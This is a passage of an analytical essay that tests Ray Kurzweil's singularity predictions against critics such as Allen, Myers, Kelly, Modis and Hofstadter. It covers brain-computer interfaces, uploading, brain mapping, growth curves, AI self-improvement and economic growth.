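In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) used brain-computer interfaces as his example of careless extrapolation. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer, and four years later they could send 40 bits, or five letters, a minute. According to the extrapolation, if this trend continued, communication from the brain would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann thought this ignored how hard users had to concentrate and how little anyone knew about how specific thoughts relate to processes in the brain.

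The forecast failed. In 2021 the fastest system for producing text decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters, or 18 words, a minute, about a ninth of the speed of speech, according to Live in the Future. The forecast was cautious by its own logic, because a twentyfold gain every four years would have reached the speed of speech by about 2013. But from 2006 onwards speeds doubled roughly every three and a half years, compared with every eleven months in the period that Nordmann's opponents extrapolated from. If the slower trend holds, implants will match ordinary speech around 2030, a decade later than forecast.

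So the extrapolation was wrong about the date, but Nordmann was too pessimistic about concentration. Harrell could hardly have used his implant for thousands of hours if it had been as tedious as the systems of 2006. Nordmann's point about thoughts has held up better. Current decoders work largely because they read the brain's instructions to the mouth or hand, which researchers can match to known words and movements. Researchers have no similar way to identify an abstract idea that a person hasn't yet put into words.

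### The limit of 10 bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, argue that the brain itself would limit a faster connection. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. (Nordmann's figures count eight bits per letter, so they aren't comparable.) Zheng and Meister find similar rates in activities such as playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses, by contrast, take in around a billion bits a second.

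They conclude that a person with a high-bandwidth implant would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that Elon Musk, Neuralink's founder, could just as well use a telephone. Neuralink's best cursor scores fit this rather well. An implant can restore the normal rate to someone who has lost it, but if deliberate thought sets the limit, more electrodes won't raise that rate much.

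Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the estimate leaves out the unconscious processing that people need for balance and skilled movement. Kurzweil could extend this argument. He wants simulated neurons to join in the brain's work before any conscious answer appears, rather than have people dictate questions to a computer. The two halves of the brain already exchange signals in this way, through some 200 million fibres. The 10-bit limit applies to what a person does, not to signals inside the brain. It also measures how many options a person chooses from, not how good the choice is. A chess beginner and a grandmaster both choose from about 35 legal moves, or around 5 bits, though the grandmaster chooses far better.

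This is a good reply, but a connection that works like the brain's internal wiring would have to read and write at millions of sites, in a code that nobody yet understands. If the benefit is better choices, a chess program on a phone can already supply a grandmaster's move in 5 bits. Most of the practical advantage of superhuman AI is available without surgery, though a link would still offer speed and perhaps real understanding of why the move is good.

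### Would the merged person be the same person?

A mind that runs mostly in the cloud could outlast its body. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that billions of nanobots would scan the brain from inside, letting people back it up and recreate it in faster hardware. Nautilus asks who a person would be if part of their identity sat in the cloud and could return in a new body. Kurzweil argues that a person is a pattern of information. The body constantly replaces its molecules while the person persists, so in his view the material shouldn't matter.

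In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil takes seriously the question of whether a copy of him would still be him. If someone copied him while he slept, he would wake up as before and would object if told that his old body was no longer needed, so the copy seems to be somebody else. But if doctors replaced his brain a little at a time, he would apparently survive every step, and the result could be identical to the copy. Kurzweil puts more trust in gradual replacement, which resembles the way the body already replaces its own parts.

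But the same pattern can exist twice. If a computer runs two copies of a mind, they soon have different experiences and are clearly two people. They can't both be the original, and neither has a better claim to be. Replacing the brain gradually only postpones this problem, because once the replacement is digital, anyone with access can copy it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity matters less than whether someone continues a person's memories and character. Kurzweil could answer this objection by accepting Parfit's view, but he would then be promising people successors who resemble them, which is less than most people mean by survival.

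Kurzweil also hopes to recreate his father, which goes further than even the pattern view allows. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his plan to use 50 boxes of letters, music, bills and other papers, DNA from near the grave, and memories that nanobots would collect from living people's brains. These sources record what his father wrote and how others saw him, but the pattern in his father's brain was gone long before anyone could scan it.

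## What do his critics argue, and which objections have held up?

Kurzweil calculates his dates from hardware trends, and critics have long replied that a thinking machine also needs software that nobody knows how to write. Others dispute his view of the brain, his growth curves or his economics. Enough time has now passed to test several of these objections.

### Software and the complexity brake

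Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known case about software in MIT Technology Review. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Faster computers only run today's software faster, and human-level AI needs better software.
2. Nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.
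3. This understanding comes slowly. The further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and the more elaborate theories they need, which Allen and Greaves call the complexity brake.
4. Superhuman AI is therefore very unlikely by 2045.

Engineers might get around the second step by copying a brain from detailed scans, or by building something equivalent from scratch. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists both routes and explains why Allen expected neither to work in time. A scan shows how the parts of a brain connect but not what they do. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves compared working from a scan to simulating a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy. They expected the brake to slow AI research too. AI Impacts objects that they gave no measure of progress, so it is hard to say whether slow progress would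 still lead to a singularity by 2045.

Allen and Greaves pointed out that the law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law, and that laws like it "will work until they don't". Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book. In extracts reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he compared his law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but physicists can predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. In the same way, he argued, each technology project is unpredictable, but price-performance as a whole follows a smooth path.

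Kurzweil's analogy between technological progress and a gas is weaker than it looks. A gas is predictable because the random motions of its enormous number of molecules mostly cancel out. With N independent parts, the typical relative fluctuation is about 1/√N, which is one part in 100 billion for 10²² molecules but 10 percent for a hundred research projects. Research projects also share investors, suppliers and ideas, so they aren't independent. And physicists can derive the gas laws from mechanics, whereas Kurzweil estimates his growth rate from past data. His stronger argument was that Allen had confused the end of one method with the end of a trend, since engineers had already replaced vacuum tubes and several other technologies and the trend had continued.

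Kurzweil's forecast for brain science was far too optimistic. In a 2005 interview, he said "we need to reverse-engineer the human brain" to get the software, and that effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s were a conservative expectation (quoted in Econlib, 2005). By the end of 2025 neuroscientists had nothing close to that. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample.

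Allen and Greaves were right that a wiring diagram isn't enough to explain how a brain works. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986, and decades later they still couldn't reproduce all of its behaviour from the map. Simulations of brains have grown faster than maps of them. In November 2025 a team that included the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, but a simulation of that size doesn't explain how a mouse recognises a cat.

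However, AI progressed without any of this. A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program repeatedly has the network predict the next piece of a text, measures the error and nudges every number in the direction that would have reduced it. Nobody writes down the rules of grammar or reasoning, and the developers understand only part of what the finished network does. Systems trained this way have passed short Turing tests, so the second premise of Allen and Greaves now looks wrong. They had expected research to stall much earlier for lack of a theory of cognition, though they could still say that AI hasn't matched people at everything.

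The same history undercuts the route that Kurzweil found most convincing, though he had hedged. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, wrote that the brain was "not the only source of intelligent algorithms" and that his analysis of it was a kind of existence proof, showing that the software could be found somehow. In 2011 he added that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into the brain. He was right about software for this reason, which he mentioned but didn't emphasise. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued more directly that same month that engineers can build what they don't understand, though he was thinking of brain scans.

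The complexity brake has held up better than the conclusion Allen and Greaves drew from it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies kept hiring more researchers. Progress can therefore stay exponential for decades despite the brake, as long as research effort grows fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty.

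A sudden change of method can also restart progress that has slowed. The neurologist Steven Novella, in The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), argued that in some fields each small gain is much harder than the last. His example was speech recognition, one of Kurzweil's specialities, where accuracy had almost stopped improving. Six years later, Microsoft researchers used neural networks to transcribe recorded phone conversations about as accurately as professionals. Novella was right about the old method, but the field found a better one within a few years, much as Kurzweil's theory of successive S-curves predicts.

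### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

Kurzweil had another reason to think the software was within reach. The human genome has three billion base pairs at two bits each, which he rounds to 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so he estimates that it compresses to about 50 million bytes. Half of that describes the brain, he says, and 25 million bytes is about a million lines of code. A brain has some 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to list, so the design must consist of simple modules repeated many times. For the cortex he counted about a billion copies of one module. (By 2013 the figure was 300 million.)

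The biologist PZ Myers attacked this argument in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, writing, "The genome is not the program; it’s the data." He argued that the program is the organism's development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. Biologists couldn't learn what RHEB does from its sequence, so they had to work out by experiment how it interacts with other proteins.

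Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive a brain from its genome. He was only putting a limit on the information in the brain's design before it interacts with its environment. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that counting the transistors in an Intel processor puts no limit on the complexity of the programs it runs. Novella added that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. For example, the visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language.

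Kurzweil is right on the narrow point that development adds no information beyond the starting data, the rules of development and every outside influence, since anyone who knew all three could in principle reproduce the result. But his 50 million bytes cover only the starting data. A short description can also be extremely hard to find or to run. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce this one, and simulating the chemistry of a growing embryo would need far more computing than simulating the adult's neurons.

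Modern AI partly supports both sides. A few hundred lines of code can define the structure of a language model, so a system that learns can have a very compact design, as Kurzweil said. But the model can do almost nothing until training on an enormous collection of text sets the values of billions of numbers, which is close to what Myers and Novella said about brains.

Myers also predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to take an unknown protein sequence and describe all of its functions, and he was right. But in the same post he listed protein folding, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, as an unsolved first step. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins in late 2020 by learning from known structures.

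### Does the curve have a special moment?

In his 2006 Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, objects to reading a singularity off a graph. He argues that an exponential curve looks the same at every point. If a quantity grows as e^(kt), moving forward by *a* years multiplies everything by e^(ka), which has the same effect as relabelling the vertical axis. The steep part therefore always appears at the right-hand edge of the chart, whether the chart ends in 1800 or 2006. An exponential has no "knee of the curve", the point at which Kurzweil had written that growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive.

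Kurzweil conceded the mathematical point in his reply, agreeing that growth is smooth and that the Singularity "is not a discrete event". He explained that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that outsiders can't see past. He also argued that a quantity's level matters, not just its rate of growth. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes in a few years, only some thousands of scientists noticed. Ten years later the network grew at the same rate, from 10 million to 80 million nodes, and changed the world.

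This is a good answer to Kelly, because a smooth curve can cross an important threshold, such as the point where machines match people. But it makes the date depend entirely on the choice of threshold, which is already the weak point of the 2045 calculation. Kelly reposted his essay twenty years later and still calls the Singularity "an ongoing illusion". In the comments, he appears to have replied to a reader, granting that an abrupt change of another kind could come "any day now". His objection was always to the graph, and it doesn't address how far AI will go.

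### S-curves and milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis objects to how Kurzweil used data that Modis himself had collected. Kurzweil's first chapter uses Modis's lists of milestones in the history of the universe, from the big bang to the internet, to show that major events come ever closer together. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis accused Kurzweil of failing to check weak data, though not of choosing convenient milestones. Modis had warned that two of his fourteen lists weren't independent, and one of those was his own guesswork. Kurzweil kept all fourteen, added an average of thirteen of them as if it were another source, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

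Modis (2012) ends *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* by suggesting that milestones may crowd toward the present just because people remember recent events better. His combined list has 28 milestones, from 15.5 billion years ago to 5 years ago, and on average each is a little under half as old as the one before. If people forget most of what happened long ago, they could produce such a list even if the pace of change had never varied. This is a serious problem for the milestone charts, though it doesn't affect the data on computer prices.

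Modis's main argument is that all natural growth follows an S-curve. The simplest version is the logistic function:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and X is close to Me^(α(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential. Early data therefore can't show which curve a trend is following. When the exponential is 15 percent above the S-curve, X has reached 13 percent of its ceiling and can increase only about sevenfold. Modis estimated from American oil production, world population and Moore's law that Kurzweil's "knee" comes at 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling, which leaves at most a fourteenfold increase.

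Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that information technology was beginning to reach the knee of the curve. The 11,200-fold gain in computing per dollar that he reports for 2005 to 2023 is far beyond Modis's limit. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent of the population within a decade. By 2024, about two thirds of the world's population was online. Modis's method for finding the limit has failed, at least for computing, though he is surely right that no exponential lasts forever, and Kurzweil agrees.

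Neither man's curve fits the later milestones very well. An exponential fitted to Modis's data put the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and reached infinite change shortly after 2022. In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that none of them had appeared. His logistic fit put the next milestone in 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone that had already arrived, comparable to the internet, and moved the next one to about 2050. So by his own count, AI arrived several years before the logistic fit's date for the next milestone and more than a decade after the exponential's.

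Modis (2026) still finds that the timing of milestones up to AI fits a logistic pattern, and that change may soon slow. Andrey Korotayev reanalysed similar milestone data and also interprets the supposed singularity as an inflection point, after which the pace of change gradually falls. I doubt anyone can settle the matter this way, because there are so few data points and the forecaster decides what counts as a milestone.

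### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, took Kurzweil seriously earlier than most academics did. In 2000 he organised a symposium at Stanford on whether robots would replace humanity by 2100, and he later wrote an essay on Moore's law and the fate of humanity. He told *American Scientist* in 2007 that the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas". He found it very hard to separate the good ideas from the rubbish, partly because the people involved were smart.

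Hofstadter objected to Kurzweil's forecast on both timing and values. In a 2008 interview, he called Kurzweil's apparent optimism a pessimistic view of the human mind and said he was glad AI still had a very long way to go, according to Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI*. He also said that Kurzweil's ideas, if they came true, would "spell the end of human life", as Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* reports. Years later he told an interviewer for Quartz's *Q&A* that existing AI wasn't intelligent at all.

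Hofstadter gave up the first objection in 2023, when he no longer thought that machines were safely far from human intelligence. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that the progress of AI had shaken some of his deepest beliefs. The compiler of the excerpts notes that he had been voicing similar worries in private since at least 2014. He didn't withdraw his objection about values, and the prospect now frightened him more because it seemed close. He also didn't endorse nanobots in the brain or the year 2045. His reversal supports Kurzweil's forecast that machines will match people, but has little bearing on the forecast that people will merge with them.

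### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Kurzweil's forecast that technical change will outrun human understanding depends on machines improving their successors. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports that some experts disagreed, arguing that AI can't yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter.

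Kelly had questioned this feedback in 2006, arguing that a mind might be clever enough to build its equal but not something much better. The writer Ramez Naam made a similar argument with numbers, suggesting that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence. If it does, and a human team builds an AI twice as intelligent as itself, that AI can solve design problems twice as hard as the team could, so its successor is √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as it is. The next generation improves by a factor of about 1.2, and no later generation exceeds four times the team's intelligence. If difficulty rises only in proportion to intelligence, each generation is twice as intelligent as the last. More chips, more copies of the AI or more time per generation would raise the fourfold limit, and nobody knows which assumption about difficulty is closer to the truth.

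Evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed on whether AI is speeding up its own development. The company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026).

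The October report deserves more weight, because it gives measurements and Kavukcuoglu was speaking in general terms about his own products. But both could be true if each advance takes more research effort than the last, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, and AI is doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. In that case, the feedback Kurzweil describes exists, but so far it has only offset the complexity brake. With a real acceleration, an index would rise faster each year without a matching increase in spending on computing.

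### Cheaper computing and economic growth

Even rapid progress in AI need not transform the economy at the same speed. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005, argued in *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026) that cheaper computing need not bring explosive growth. For example, suppose computing makes up a tenth of the cost of everything people produce and can't replace the other nine tenths. If computing became free, the same resources would produce only about 11 percent more, however many times its price had halved.

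Official figures do not show American growth accelerating as Kurzweil expected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that real growth stayed on trend from 2002 to 2024 and exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. He argues that official statistics miss much of the value of free digital products. They probably do miss some, but the missing value would have to be very large and growing quickly to hide the acceleration he expected.

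The calculation changes if computers can do the other nine tenths of the work. Human-level AI could replace labour, which accounts for more than half of all income in rich countries, and capable robots could extend this to physical jobs. Growth before 2024 is therefore a poor guide to growth after such machines arrive. Even then, factories, power stations and clinical trials would take time, and the slowest of them to improve would limit the rest.
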